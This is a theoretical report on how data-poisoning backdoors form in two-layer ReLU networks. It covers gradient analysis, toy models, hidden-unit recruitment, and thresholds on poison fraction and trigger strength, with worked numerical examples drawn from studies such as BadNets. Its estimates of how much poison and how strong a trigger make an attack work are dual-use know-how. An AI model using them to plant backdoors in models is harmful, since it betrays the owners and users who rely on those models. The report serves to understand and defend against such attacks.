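# How data poisoning implants backdoors in two-layer neural networks: gradient dynamics and theory

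## What is a backdoor, and why study it in a two-layer network?

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a machine-learning model. When an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, the model gives an answer that an attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. The most studied way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts altered samples into the model's training data.

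Suppose an attacker alters 75 photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The attacker chooses photographs of frogs, trucks and other non-birds, puts a black-and-white pattern of three by three pixels in one corner of each, and changes their labels to "bird". Someone else then trains a network on the whole collection in the ordinary way. The network still classifies a plain frog as a frog, but it classifies a frog with the pattern in the corner as a bird. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) ran this attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* and found it very effective with 75 altered photographs, or 0.15% of the training set.

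*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on handwritten digits and traffic signs. In one experiment, the trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a digit. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, poisoning raised the error on clean digits by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of triggered digits received the attacker's label. An owner who tests such a network on ordinary held-out images therefore has no reason to suspect a backdoor. In another experiment, a poisoned network classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

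### What the attacker controls

In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a customer outsources training to a malicious trainer, who may alter the data, change the learning rate or set the weights by hand. They used some of this control in their digit experiments, where they sometimes had to adjust the learning rate and batch size before training converged. Turner and colleagues credit Chen and co-workers, also in 2017, with moving the attack to a setting where the attacker can change only the data. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between poisoning the data and controlling the training in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defences.

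This report uses the weaker threat model, in which the attacker can influence training only through the data. The attacker controls n_p of the n training samples, where n_p is the poison count and p = n_p/n is the poison fraction. He chooses the trigger and the target class (the answer he wants), and he can add the trigger to inputs once the model is in use. He cannot control the architecture, the starting weights or the learning rate. Backdoors written directly into the weights are a separate problem, because they do not have to arise through ordinary training.

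The attacker also has to decide whether to change the labels. In a dirty-label attack, he relabels the samples he has altered, as with the frogs above. In a clean-label attack, as the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) defines it, the poisoned images keep labels that look correct to a human. Attackers use clean labels because mislabelled images are easy to find. Turner and colleagues trained a plain classifier on 1,024 clean images, then used it to rank a training set containing 100 poisoned images by how well each image fitted its label. About 20 of the roughly 300 worst-fitting images were poisoned.

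However, the attack failed for nearly every class when Turner and colleagues kept the labels correct by adding the pattern only to images from the target class, even when they poisoned a quarter of that class (1,250 images). They argue that a bird labelled "bird" is easy to classify from the bird itself, so the network has little use for the pattern. When they first distorted the images to make the natural content harder to classify, 75 poisoned images were enough for a success rate above 50% for half of the classes. During training, the loss on these images stayed low with the pattern and high without it, which is fairly direct evidence that the network relied on the pattern. Dirty-label poisoning has the same effect without distortion because the flipped label already conflicts with the image's natural content, which is probably one reason most of the theory assumes it.

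### The network and how it trains

A two-layer network takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = Σ_j a_j s(w_j·x).

Each hidden unit j has hidden weights w_j, which set the input direction it responds to, and an output weight a_j, which sets the sign and size of its contribution. The sign of f(x) is the predicted class, +1 or −1. The activation function s is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, s(z) = max(z, 0), whose slope is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. If w_j·x is negative, a ReLU unit is off for that sample. It adds nothing to the output, and the sample adds nothing to the gradient for w_j. The list of units that are on for a given sample is its activation pattern.

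Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly f(x) fits the label y. Two recur in this literature:

- logistic loss: log(1 + exp(−y f(x)))
- squared loss: ½ (f(x) − y)²

Logistic loss and squared loss differ greatly on confident answers. For a sample with label +1 and output 3, the logistic loss is about 0.05, so the sample has little further effect on training. The squared loss, ½(3 − 1)², is 2, as large as if the output had been −1, so training pulls the output back down towards 1. Some results about backdoors hold for both losses and some for only one.

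Let θ be the vector of all the weights, and L(θ) the average loss over the n training samples. Gradient descent repeats the step θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where the learning rate η sets the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists like gradient flow because this equation can sometimes be solved, and its solution approximates gradient descent well when the steps are small.

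### A toy model of the data

Real photographs are too complicated for proofs, so the theory replaces them with clouds of points. Half the clean samples belong to the target class, +1, and half to the source class, −1, from which the attacker takes his samples. A clean sample is

x = yμ + ε,

where μ is the clean feature, the direction that separates the classes, and ε is Gaussian noise. A poisoned sample starts as a source-class point. The attacker adds the trigger αv to it, where v is a vector of length one (the trigger direction) and α is the trigger strength, and changes the label to +1. In the photograph example v would be the pixel pattern and α its contrast. The network then trains on three clouds:

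| Cloud | Centre | Training label | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean target class | +μ | +1 | 1/2 |
| clean source class | −μ | −1 | 1/2 − p |
| poisoned | −μ + αv | +1 | p |

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) uses exactly this set-up. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) reverses the signs and gives the poisoned fraction as a share of the source class alone, so its fraction is twice the p used here.

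The table also helps explain why clean-label poisoning fails. A clean-label sample would sit at +μ + αv with label +1, where the clean feature already predicts the correct label. For a sample at −μ + αv with label +1, the clean feature predicts the wrong label, so the network can fit it only by using v or by memorising the noise in individual samples.

Two numbers measure the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs that the trained network gets right:

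½ P(f(μ + ε) > 0) + ½ P(f(−μ + ε) < 0).

Attack success rate is the share of triggered source-class inputs that end up in the target class:

P(f(−μ + αv + ε) > 0).

The attacker needs both clean accuracy and the attack success rate to be high, but the attack success rate is only meaningful against a baseline. Suppose the noise has variance one in every direction, μ has length 2 and nobody has poisoned the data. The best classifier is then f(x) = μ·x, with a clean accuracy of about 97.7%. If the trigger v is at right angles to μ, adding it does not change f, and the attack success rate is 2.3%, the ordinary error rate. If v leans towards +μ instead, a strong enough trigger pushes source points over the boundary of a clean model. Seddik and Seddik reasonably do not count this as a backdoor, and state their scaling laws for triggers that have no overlap with the clean feature after accounting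 for the shape of the noise. Flynn and colleagues make a similar assumption, arguing that two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular and that nobody designs a corner patch to resemble the difference between two classes.

The trigger need not be equally strong in training and at test time, which matters when comparing papers. Flynn and colleagues fix the test trigger and vary only the training strength α, whereas Seddik and Seddik use the same α for both.

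The toy model is a simplification, since a real patch overwrites pixels instead of adding to them, and images are not Gaussian. Li and Liu (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, model the patch somewhat more realistically. They divide each input into pieces, put the class feature in one of them, and let the trigger replace a piece that held only background. The Gaussian assumption has been more accurate than one might expect, at least for simple models. Flynn and colleagues trained logistic regression on two CIFAR-10 classes with p = 0.05, and again on Gaussian data made to imitate them, and the results matched closely.

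### Lazy training and feature learning

The same two-layer network can train in two regimes. In the lazy regime, the hidden weights barely move from their random starting values. The activation patterns also barely change, so the network acts as a linear model on fixed random features. In the feature-learning regime, which some papers call "rich" or "active", the hidden weights turn towards directions present in the data.

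Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named the lazy regime and defined it precisely. Training is lazy when the loss falls a long way while the derivative of the network's output with respect to its weights hardly changes. They showed that almost any model can be made to train lazily by multiplying its output by a large constant c, provided the output starts at zero. Over a fixed training time, the weights then move only by an amount of order 1/c, because a tiny movement is enough to change the scaled output, and the network stays within order 1/c of its linear approximation. Larger starting weights have the same effect in a ReLU network, provided the initial output stays small. They illustrated this with a two-layer ReLU network trained on data generated by three hidden units. When the starting weights were small, the network's hidden units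 turned to match the directions of the three that generated the data. When the starting weights were large, the network also fitted the training data, but its hidden units hardly moved and it did worse on new data.

Width also affects whether training is lazy. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* (2024) lists the conditions for laziness as a very large number of units relative to the data, large starting weights, a small learning rate and, for some losses, early stopping. But *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) stresses that even an infinitely wide network need not be lazy, because laziness depends on how the output is scaled. It adds that linearised networks are much less powerful than fully trained ones. Chizat and colleagues found that image networks of the kind used in practice performed worse when forced into the lazy regime. It seems best to treat lazy training as a tractable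 baseline and not as a description of what practitioners do. *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks* also describes networks that are lazy in some directions while they learn features in others.

How a network can come to detect a trigger depends on whether it trains in the lazy or the feature-learning regime. A random unit direction in d dimensions has an average squared overlap of only 1/d with the trigger direction v. Lazy training can use only the slight sensitivity to v that the random units happen to have, while in the feature-learning regime a unit can turn towards v.

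### Why two layers

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, has no hidden units, so no part of it can be reserved for the trigger. An attacker can still backdoor it, and Flynn and colleagues analyze models of this kind. But adding the trigger αv changes the output by α(w·v) for every input, and the same sensitivity w·v lets ordinary variation along v disturb the score of every clean input.

One ReLU unit is enough to change that. Let v be at right angles to μ, and take a unit with hidden weights v + bμ for some positive b. At the centre of the clean source class, its input is −b‖μ‖², which is negative, so the unit is off. At the centre of the poisoned cloud, its input is α − b‖μ‖², so the unit turns on when α exceeds b‖μ‖². With a positive output weight, it then pushes the output towards +1. It is also on for the clean target class, where a push towards +1 is harmless. The unit stays off for clean source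 points with small amounts of noise along v, whereas a linear model cannot ignore such noise.

This example is hand-made and does not show that training would find such a unit, but similar units do turn up in practice. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of their digit network that appeared to be dedicated to the trigger. In their traffic-sign network, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present. A two-layer network is the simplest standard architecture for studying how such units arise. Seddik and Seddik use an even smaller model, which adds a single squared term (u·x)² to a linear model, and they call it the smallest model with a trainable nonlinear feature.

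Adding layers makes the equations much harder to solve, because each layer's features then depend on the changing weights of the layers below. Exact solutions exist for deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function, and *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) derives them across both training regimes. Without an activation function, however, such a network computes a linear function of its input and has no units that switch on for some samples and off for others.

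Theory that follows the training process began to appear only in the 2020s, several years after the attack. According to Li and Liu, earlier theoretical work studied what a class of models can represent (for instance, whether it has enough spare capacity to memorise a trigger), not what gradient descent does with poisoned data. Their paper follows gradient descent on the logistic loss in a two-layer convolutional network, with the output weights fixed at one so that only the hidden weights move. They believed it to be the first such analysis for a convolutional network. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) studied the extreme case of n_p = 1. The two 2026 papers instead solve for the weights at which training ends up, Flynn and colleagues for linear models and Seddik and Seddik for a single squared feature whose direction they fix in advance.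 This yields sharper formulas than following the training path does, but it cannot explain how a hidden unit comes to point at the trigger, which requires starting with the gradient.

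## How does a poisoned sample change the gradient?

On one sample (x, y), the slope of the logistic loss with respect to the output f(x) is −y e, where

e = 1 / (1 + exp(y f(x))).

The error e is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. It is 1/2 when the output is 0, about 0.05 when the output has magnitude 3 and the correct sign, and about 0.95 when it has magnitude 3 and the wrong sign.

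The chain rule gives the rest. A small change in the hidden weights w_j changes the output by a_j times the change along x if unit j is on, and by nothing if it is off. A small change in the output weight a_j changes the output in proportion to the unit's response s(w_j·x). Gradient descent moves against the slope, so one sample moves the weights as follows, up to the learning rate η and the factor 1/n from averaging:

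- hidden weights w_j: e × y × a_j × (1 if unit j is on, else 0) × x
- output weight a_j: e × y × s(w_j·x)

Each sample therefore moves the hidden weights along its input, forwards or backwards depending on the signs of y and a_j. Squared loss gives the same formulas with e replaced by 1 − y f(x), which has no upper limit and can be negative.

Suppose a hidden unit with weights w_j has a positive output weight and is active on a source-class sample x = −μ + ε. With its true label, −1, the sample pushes w_j along μ − ε. After the attacker adds the trigger αv and changes the label to +1, the sample pushes w_j along −μ + αv + ε. The flipped label reverses the push along the clean feature μ, and the trigger adds a push along v.

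### Adding up the data set

Let G_j be the sum of e y x over the samples for which unit j is on. One step of gradient descent changes w_j by (η/n) a_j G_j. A ReLU unit that is on outputs w_j·x, so the same step changes a_j by (η/n) w_j·G_j.

Now let C_j be the total error of the clean samples for which unit j is on, and P_j the total error of the poisoned ones. For a clean sample, y x = μ + yε, whichever class it belongs to. The sum then splits into three parts:

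G_j = (C_j − P_j) μ + α P_j v + noise,

where the noise is the sum of e y ε over the samples for which the unit is on. Clean samples push along +μ and poisoned samples along −μ. Only poisoned samples push systematically along v.

Li and Liu obtain the same split in their model of images cut into pieces. They note that poisoning harms the clean feature in two ways, since the poisoned samples push against it and fewer clean samples remain to strengthen it. Their activation function is cubic near zero, so its slope, (w_j·x)², replaces the on/off factor of a ReLU in the gradient. A unit therefore receives almost no push from a feature or trigger it is not yet aligned with.

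### Why a few samples can stand out

The poisoned samples all push along v with the same sign, so the sum of N equal pushes grows like N. Clean samples also push along v, since their noise has some component in that direction, but the signs are random, so the sum of N of these pushes grows only like √N.

*Coherent Gradients* (Chatterjee, 2020) uses this kind of reinforcement to explain why networks generalise from real data even though they can fit random data. Similar examples have similar gradients, so training favours changes that reduce the loss on many examples at once. A trigger is an extreme case because the attacker puts the same pattern into every poisoned sample.

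Suppose n = 1,000, n_p = 20, μ has length 1, and the noise along v has standard deviation s. Suppose also that each unit is on for half the samples in each cloud and that training has just begun, so every error is 1/2. The pushes below are in units of a_j/n.

- Ten poisoned samples are active, so P_j = 5 and the push along v is 5α.
- About 490 clean samples are active, and their random pushes along v have a typical total of ½ s√490, or about 11s.

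The trigger's push equals the typical noise when α is about 2.2s. In general, the poison starts to stand out when

n_p α > s√(2n), roughly.

Signal and noise are equal at this point, so an attacker would need two or three times as much for a reliable push. The formula also leaves out a small bias. A unit is more often active on samples whose noise aligns with its weights, so the noise among active samples does not average exactly to zero. The bias is about the same in both classes, so their opposite labels cancel most of it.

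With α and s fixed, the number of poisoned samples at the threshold grows as the square root of n. If the training set grows from 1,000 to 100,000 samples, the attacker needs 200 poisoned samples instead of 20, and the poisoned fraction falls from 2% to 0.2%.

The attacker also needs the samples to share a trigger. If each of the 20 had its own random pattern of strength α, the ten active ones would push in unrelated directions, and their sum would have length about 1.6α instead of 5α. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) includes a lemma on this effect for groups of outlying examples in general. A group whose gradients share a direction keeps its influence on the average gradient, but randomising the directions should make that influence collapse, even if every example stays equally far from the rest of the data.

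### The clean feature still receives far more push

It takes a much smaller push along v to stand out from the noise than to match the clean feature. In the example, the clean samples push along μ with a total of 245 and the poisoned samples push back with 5, leaving 240. Without the attack, the total would have been 250. The attack therefore reduces the clean feature's initial push by 4%, half from the flipped labels and half from the missing clean samples.

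For the trigger's push to equal that of the clean feature, α would have to be 48 times the length of μ. The general condition is

α > ‖μ‖(1 − 2p)/p.

At a fixed poison fraction, adding training data makes the trigger easier to distinguish from noise but does not strengthen it relative to the clean feature in the gradient.

A backdoor can work below this threshold. A triggered input contains αv, so moving the weights along v changes its output in proportion to α. To first order, the initial step changes the output on a triggered source input in proportion to 5α² − 240, which is positive once α exceeds about 6.9. Real classes also have more than one distinguishing feature. Li and Liu give each clean sample one of K features, which divides the push on any single feature by K. With 48 features in the example, a trigger of the same length as a feature would receive as large a push as each feature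 does.

Clean source samples also help the attacker, because they stop the network from learning that ordinary source-class content means +1. A network trained only on poisoned samples could fit them that way, since each one pushes the weights along −μ and +v together and so does not single out the trigger.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, demonstrated the effect on handwritten digits. They trained a small fully connected network on correct labels, then fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 with a white corner patch and the label 7, together with 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. The patch made the network classify 9.8% of test 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. When they added 9,000 clean digits from 0 to 4, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%, so the increase came from the contrast with the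 poisoned digits rather than the amount of data. The clean digits from 0 to 4 made the backdoor spread further beyond the poisoned classes, but within those classes the patch almost always worked with or without them.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights. The model has one feature for the ordinary content and one for the trigger. After training on n_p poisoned and n_c clean samples, a triggered input from outside the training task shows a fraction

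L = 1 / (1 + k_v/n_p + k_v/(k_μ + q n_c))

of the poisoned behaviour. Here q runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the clean samples resemble the poisoned ones, while k_v and k_μ express the penalties on the trigger and content weights. They assume that content is the larger feature, so that k_μ is much smaller than k_v. With their illustrative values (k_μ = 50, k_v = 1,500) and 5,000 poisoned samples, L rises from 0.03 with no clean data to 0.76 with 100,000 closely matching clean samples.

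Clean data probably helps the attacker until the ambiguity is gone, then hinders them. This would explain why the result seems to contradict the threshold above, where more clean data means more noise along v. The ridge model has no such noise, and the toy example starts with plenty of contrast. In language-model experiments, Clarke and colleagues found that at very low poison fractions, further clean data weakened the backdoor again once a training batch contained fewer than one poisoned sample on average.

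### When the trigger overlaps the clean feature

So far v has been at right angles to μ. Let ρ be the cosine of the angle between them. Clean samples then push systematically along v too, and the total push along v in the example becomes

5α + 240ρ.

A positive ρ means that the trigger points partly towards the target class. At ρ = 0.1, the clean feature contributes 24, about as much as the poison does at α = 5. For noise of size s in every direction, Seddik and Seddik give the success rate of such a trigger against an unpoisoned linear classifier as Φ((αρ − ‖μ‖)/s), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If μ has length 1, a trigger with α = 2 and ρ = 1/2 succeeds half the time without any poisoning.

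If ρ is negative, the clean data reduces the poison's push along v. For α = 3, an overlap of −0.06 is enough to cancel it. Chance overlaps are usually smaller. Two random directions among the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image have a typical overlap of 0.018. That would change the push along v by about 4 in either direction, compared with 15 from the poison.

Li and Liu estimate that their model tolerates an overlap of order pα³ for features of length one. For ReLU units, the figure is of order pα. Their estimate has two extra factors of α because the slope of their activation function depends on the square of the input. They also give an upper limit on the overlap, below which the poison doesn't disturb the clean feature, but their theorems assume that the features are exactly orthogonal and so don't overlap.

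### How the push changes during training

Every push is proportional to an error, and the errors move away from 1/2 during training. In the table, which continues the example, a fitted sample has an output of magnitude 3 with the same sign as its training label. In the third row, the network has learned the clean feature but not the trigger, so it outputs −3 for poisoned samples, as it would for any other source sample.

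| What the network has fitted | Push along μ | Push along v | Typical noise along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 240 | 5α | 11s |
| poisoned samples only | 245 | 0.5α | 11s |
| clean samples only | 14 | 9.5α | 3s |
| both | 23 | 0.5α | 1s |

If the network fits the poisoned samples first, their contribution to the gradient drops to a tenth of its initial size and falls back towards the noise. Li and Liu similarly prove that once some unit responds strongly to the trigger, that response grows per step by at most order ηpα² exp(−r), up to logarithmic factors, where r is the largest response of any unit to the trigger. Early fitting seems to be common in practice. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared training loss on poisoned and clean samples for nine attacks. The poisoned loss always dropped much faster in the first few epochs (passes through the training set), and it dropped fastest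 for the strongest attacks.

In the third row, by contrast, clean errors have nearly vanished while poisoned errors have almost doubled, so a trigger with α of only 1.4 receives as much push as the clean feature. If the network kept ignoring the trigger, the push along μ would fall to zero at an output of log((n − n_p)/n_p), or about 3.9 in the example, because the large errors on 20 poisoned samples would then balance the small errors on 980 clean ones. Li and Liu's analysis of late training contains a similar ceiling, of order log n, on the response to the clean feature when the response to the trigger lags behind. The time each feature takes to learn determines which row of the table a network passes through.

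The reversal is one case of a more general limit on the coherence argument. According to *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022), Chatterjee's intuition holds only at the very beginning of training, when the model still misclassifies most examples. Later, a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the gradient. Poisoned samples are difficult by construction for a network that has learned the clean feature first.

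At the start of training, a larger poison fraction always increases the push along v, but this initial push doesn't reliably predict the final weights. Under squared loss, Flynn and colleagues found that a larger poison fraction can increase the final alignment with v when α is small but reduce it when α is large. To leading order, the alignment with μ falls as the poison fraction rises, as the flipped labels would suggest.

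### Gradients measured in real networks

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, measured gradients while developing a defence. They gave a deep image network a shallow branch, running directly from the input to the final classifier, as a decoy for the backdoor. The network averages the two branches' probabilities to make its prediction. For eight attacks, they compared the two branches by the size of the loss gradient at their raw output scores.

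Before training, the ratio was about 1.0 for both poisoned and clean samples, and the two branches' gradients pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.99). Over the first six epochs, the ratio stayed near 1.0 for clean samples, but for poisoned samples it rose above 20 with the BadNets patch and above 1,000 with SIG and PCBA, two clean-label attacks. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to poisoned gradients adding up across a batch while clean gradients partly cancel, a difference that a simple branch can exploit quickly.

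The numbers fit that account but do not test it directly, because they compare two branches rather than the gradients of different samples. Since the loss depends on the averaged probabilities, the gradient at each branch is also proportional to the probability that the branch already gives to the training label, multiplied by a term for its remaining error. A ratio of 1,000 may therefore mostly reflect that the shallow branch has learned the trigger and the deep one has not. Zhu and colleagues also gave the shallow branch an attention mechanism to pick out trigger patterns.

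Wu and colleagues measured agreement between samples more directly. For each weight, they divided the squared mean of its gradient across samples by the variance, so a high value means most samples push the weight in the same direction. They used CIFAR-10 and the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second image into each poisoned photograph. Poisoned samples had larger gradients than clean ones, and their gradients agreed more for a prolonged period. In the toy model, clean samples also agree because they all share μ, but real photographs of a class have no single common feature. With more poison or a stronger trigger, the poisoned samples' gradients were smaller and agreed less, as one would expect if the network fits these samples sooner and their gradients then shrink.

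Li and Liu computed the average gradient over poisoned samples and over clean samples, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with p = 0.05. The poisoned average was larger during the first five epochs. Gradients that point in random directions cancel when averaged, so this is some evidence that the poisoned samples' gradients point in similar directions, although larger errors on individual poisoned samples would also make their average larger.

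The results for small patches are less consistent. Li and Liu and *Anti-Backdoor Learning* both found that the loss fell faster on BadNets samples than on clean ones, but Wu and colleagues found that it fell more slowly. They suspect that data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training, disrupts a small patch. In the toy model, v would then vary from sample to sample, so the pushes would no longer point in the same direction.

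*COLLIDER* (2022), a paper on a training method that resists backdoors, conflicts more sharply with the coherence argument. It reports that poisoned gradients tend to be larger but scattered, while clean gradients lie closer together. Scattered gradients can still share a component that adds up across samples. With s = 1 and α = 3 in 3,072 dimensions, the noise in a single sample has length of about 55, so two poisoned samples have nearly perpendicular gradients even though both contain the same trigger. But clean samples contain the same noise, so it cannot explain why their gradients would look less scattered. The timing may matter, since *COLLIDER* measured gradient sizes after three epochs. By then, a network may already have fitted the typical poisoned samples, so that those still producing large errors are mostly unusual ones.

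## Which hidden units pick up the trigger?

The effect of a poisoned sample x on a hidden unit depends on whether the unit is active on x and on the sign of the unit's output weight, which gives four cases.

| Unit on the poisoned input | Output weight | Push on the hidden weights | Push on the output weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | positive | towards x | up | the response grows |
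| active | negative | away from x | up, towards zero | the response shrinks until the unit is off |
| inactive | positive | none | none | no change |
| inactive | negative | none | none | no change |

In the first case, the poisoned sample recruits the unit. The unit turns towards the trigger, so it stays active, and its output weight grows. Both changes make the sample's next push on the unit larger, so recruitment reinforces itself. In the second case, the sample silences the unit. The unit turns away from the trigger until it no longer responds to the poisoned input, and then the sample stops pushing it.

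Recruiting and silencing both raise the output on triggered inputs. To first order, the poisoned sample's push changes its own output through an active unit j in proportion to

e (a_j² ‖x‖² + (w_j·x)²).

The first term comes from the hidden weights and the second from the output weight. Both are squares, so the sign of a_j makes no difference. But silencing a unit that contributed −0.03 to the output can raise the output by at most 0.03, while recruiting a unit has no such limit. The output on a triggered input can become positive only if at least one unit with a positive output weight is active on that input.

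### How many units can a poisoned sample recruit?

If the starting weights are random and symmetric around zero, each unit has a 50% chance of being active on a given poisoned input and a 50% chance of having a positive output weight. On average, then, a quarter of the units are candidates to pick up the trigger. The chance that a network of m units has no candidates is 0.75^m, which is 5.6% for 10 units and less than one in a million for 50. Using several poisoned samples with different noise slightly raises the attacker's chances, because a unit that is inactive on one sample may be active on another.

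*Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2023) uses almost the same argument for clean data. A unit with a positive output weight has at least a 50% chance of starting out active on some sample of the positive class. With m such units, the probability that at least one starts out active on such a sample is at least 1 − 2^(−m), so even a modest width is enough here too.

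Being a candidate is no guarantee of being recruited, however, because the clean samples push on the same units.

### One training step in numbers

This example uses the toy data without noise, so each cloud is a single point. The first coordinate runs along μ and the second along v, with ‖μ‖ = 1, α = 2 and p = 0.05.

| Point | Label | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|
| clean target class (1, 0) | +1 | 0.50 |
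| clean source class (−1, 0) | −1 | 0.45 |
| poisoned (−1, 2) | +1 | 0.05 |

The learning rate is 1, and every error is 1/2 because training has just begun. A unit with hidden weights (−0.1, 0.1) is off for the clean target point. Its activation is 0.1 for the clean source point and 0.3 for the poisoned point.

If the unit's output weight is +0.1, the poisoned point changes its hidden weights by 0.1 × 0.05 × ½ × (−1, 2) = (−0.0025, 0.005), and the clean source point changes them by (0.0225, 0). The total change is (0.020, 0.005). If the output weight is −0.1, both changes have the opposite sign, and the total is (−0.020, −0.005).

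Along v, the positive unit moves towards the trigger and the negative unit moves away from it, as in the four cases. But the triggered input also contains −μ, and the clean source point pushes the positive unit away from −μ and the negative unit towards it, so the positive unit's response to the poisoned point falls from 0.30 to 0.29, while the negative unit's rises to 0.31. With the poisoned point alone, the response would have been 0.3125 for the positive unit and 0.2875 for the negative unit.

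The output weights also move the wrong way for the attacker. Both fall by 0.015, to 0.085 and −0.115. The clean source data has outweighed the poison in both units, and the output on the triggered input has fallen.

### Where the two units end up

While all the weights are small, the network's outputs stay close to zero and the errors stay close to 1/2. Both units then follow simple paths under gradient flow.

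The positive unit moves in a straight line to (0, 0.125), where it turns on for the clean target point and off for the clean source point. It then continues to (0.45, 0.225), where its response to the triggered point (−1, 2) reaches zero. After that, only the clean target point moves it, so it keeps growing along (1, 0) and becomes an ordinary detector of the target class.

The negative unit's weights move toward the direction (−4, −1), and the unit stays active on the poisoned point. It still learns something about the trigger, since in that direction it responds only half as strongly to a triggered source input as to a plain one.

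What happens next depends on the size of the starting weights. If they are ten times smaller and the network has only these two units, the positive unit goes silent on the trigger before any output exceeds about 0.06 in magnitude. As the network later fits the clean points, their errors shrink and the error on the poisoned point rises. The poison then dominates the negative unit and turns it to the direction (−2, −1), where its response to the poisoned point is exactly zero. The network ends up classifying both clean points correctly, but both units are silent on the triggered input, so its output there is zero and the attack fails. The loss on the poisoned point stays at log 2, or about 0.69, because no positive unit is left to reduce it.

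A stronger trigger changes the outcome. Once the positive unit is active on the clean target point and the poisoned point, the poison raises the unit's response to the trigger in proportion to p(1 + α²), and the clean target point lowers it in proportion to 1/2. The unit stays active if

p(1 + α²) > 1/2,

which means α > 3 at p = 0.05 and α > 7 at p = 0.01. With α = 4, for example, the positive unit settles in the direction (9, 4), where it responds to the trigger and to the clean target class. It does not become a detector for the trigger alone. In this toy model, no positive unit can settle in a direction that is active on the poisoned point but off for the clean target class unless p exceeds 1/4.

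The threshold also changes as the errors change. With α = 2, the poison influences a positive unit more than the clean data does once the poisoned error is more than twice the error on the clean target class. Any positive unit still active on the trigger then can pick it up late in training. The toy example has no such units, but networks with larger starting weights, noisy data or many input directions may well have some.

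### When does an output weight keep its sign?

The four cases treat the sign of a_j as fixed, although training moves a_j too. A conservation law determines when the sign can change. Let G_j again be the sum of e y x over the samples for which unit j is active. Under gradient flow,

dw_j/dt = a_j G_j / n and da_j/dt = w_j·G_j / n.

The squares of the two weights therefore grow at the same rate:

d(a_j²)/dt = 2 a_j (w_j·G_j) / n = d‖w_j‖²/dt.

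So a_j² − ‖w_j‖² never changes. The derivation needs a ReLU unit without a bias term, because the unit's response equals its slope times w_j·x only when there is no bias. It doesn't depend on the labels or the particular loss, so it also holds for poisoned data. Du, Hu and Lee (2018) proved more generally, in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, that gradient flow in a ReLU network of any depth preserves the difference between the sum of each unit's squared incoming weights and the sum of its squared outgoing weights.

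To change sign, a_j must pass through zero, and at that moment ‖w_j‖² would equal the starting value of ‖w_j‖² − a_j². If |a_j| starts out larger than ‖w_j‖, that value is negative, so a_j cannot reach zero. If the two start out equal, a_j and w_j would have to reach zero together, which they cannot do in finite time because they shrink at most exponentially.

The units in the example lack this protection, since |a_j| is 0.10 and ‖w_j‖ is 0.14. The positive unit's output weight falls to 0.069 before rising again. If it had started at 0.05, it would have crossed zero, and the unit would have followed the negative unit's path.

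An output weight that crosses zero can also help the attacker. If the negative unit trained on the poisoned point alone, its output weight would reach zero while its response to the trigger was still 0.2. The weight would then turn positive, and the poison would recruit the unit instead of silencing it. If the output weight started at −0.15, the unit would fall silent before the weight reached zero. An active negative unit is therefore guaranteed to be silenced only when its output weight starts out at least as large in magnitude as its hidden weights.

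With finite steps, the law holds only approximately. The single step above changes a_j² − ‖w_j‖² from −0.0100 to −0.0102. Du and colleagues trained a three-layer ReLU network from small, balanced starting weights for 10,000 steps, after which the squared weights in each layer summed to about 43.

### Early alignment

The paths in the example illustrate early alignment. When a network starts from very small weights, its hidden units first turn towards a few directions set by the data while the loss hardly changes. They grow and fit the data only after this.

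Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018), in *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, first described this phase. In the notation used here, let

H(w) = Σ e y s(w·x),

with the sum over all training samples and every error at its starting value. While the outputs are near zero, each unit moves independently of the others. Units with positive output weights turn to increase H(w/‖w‖), and units with negative output weights turn to decrease it. They settle at local maxima and minima, whose number depends on the data and not on the width of the network. In the example, (1, 0) is a maximum and (−4, −1) a minimum. When α exceeds 3, a second maximum appears that is active on the trigger.

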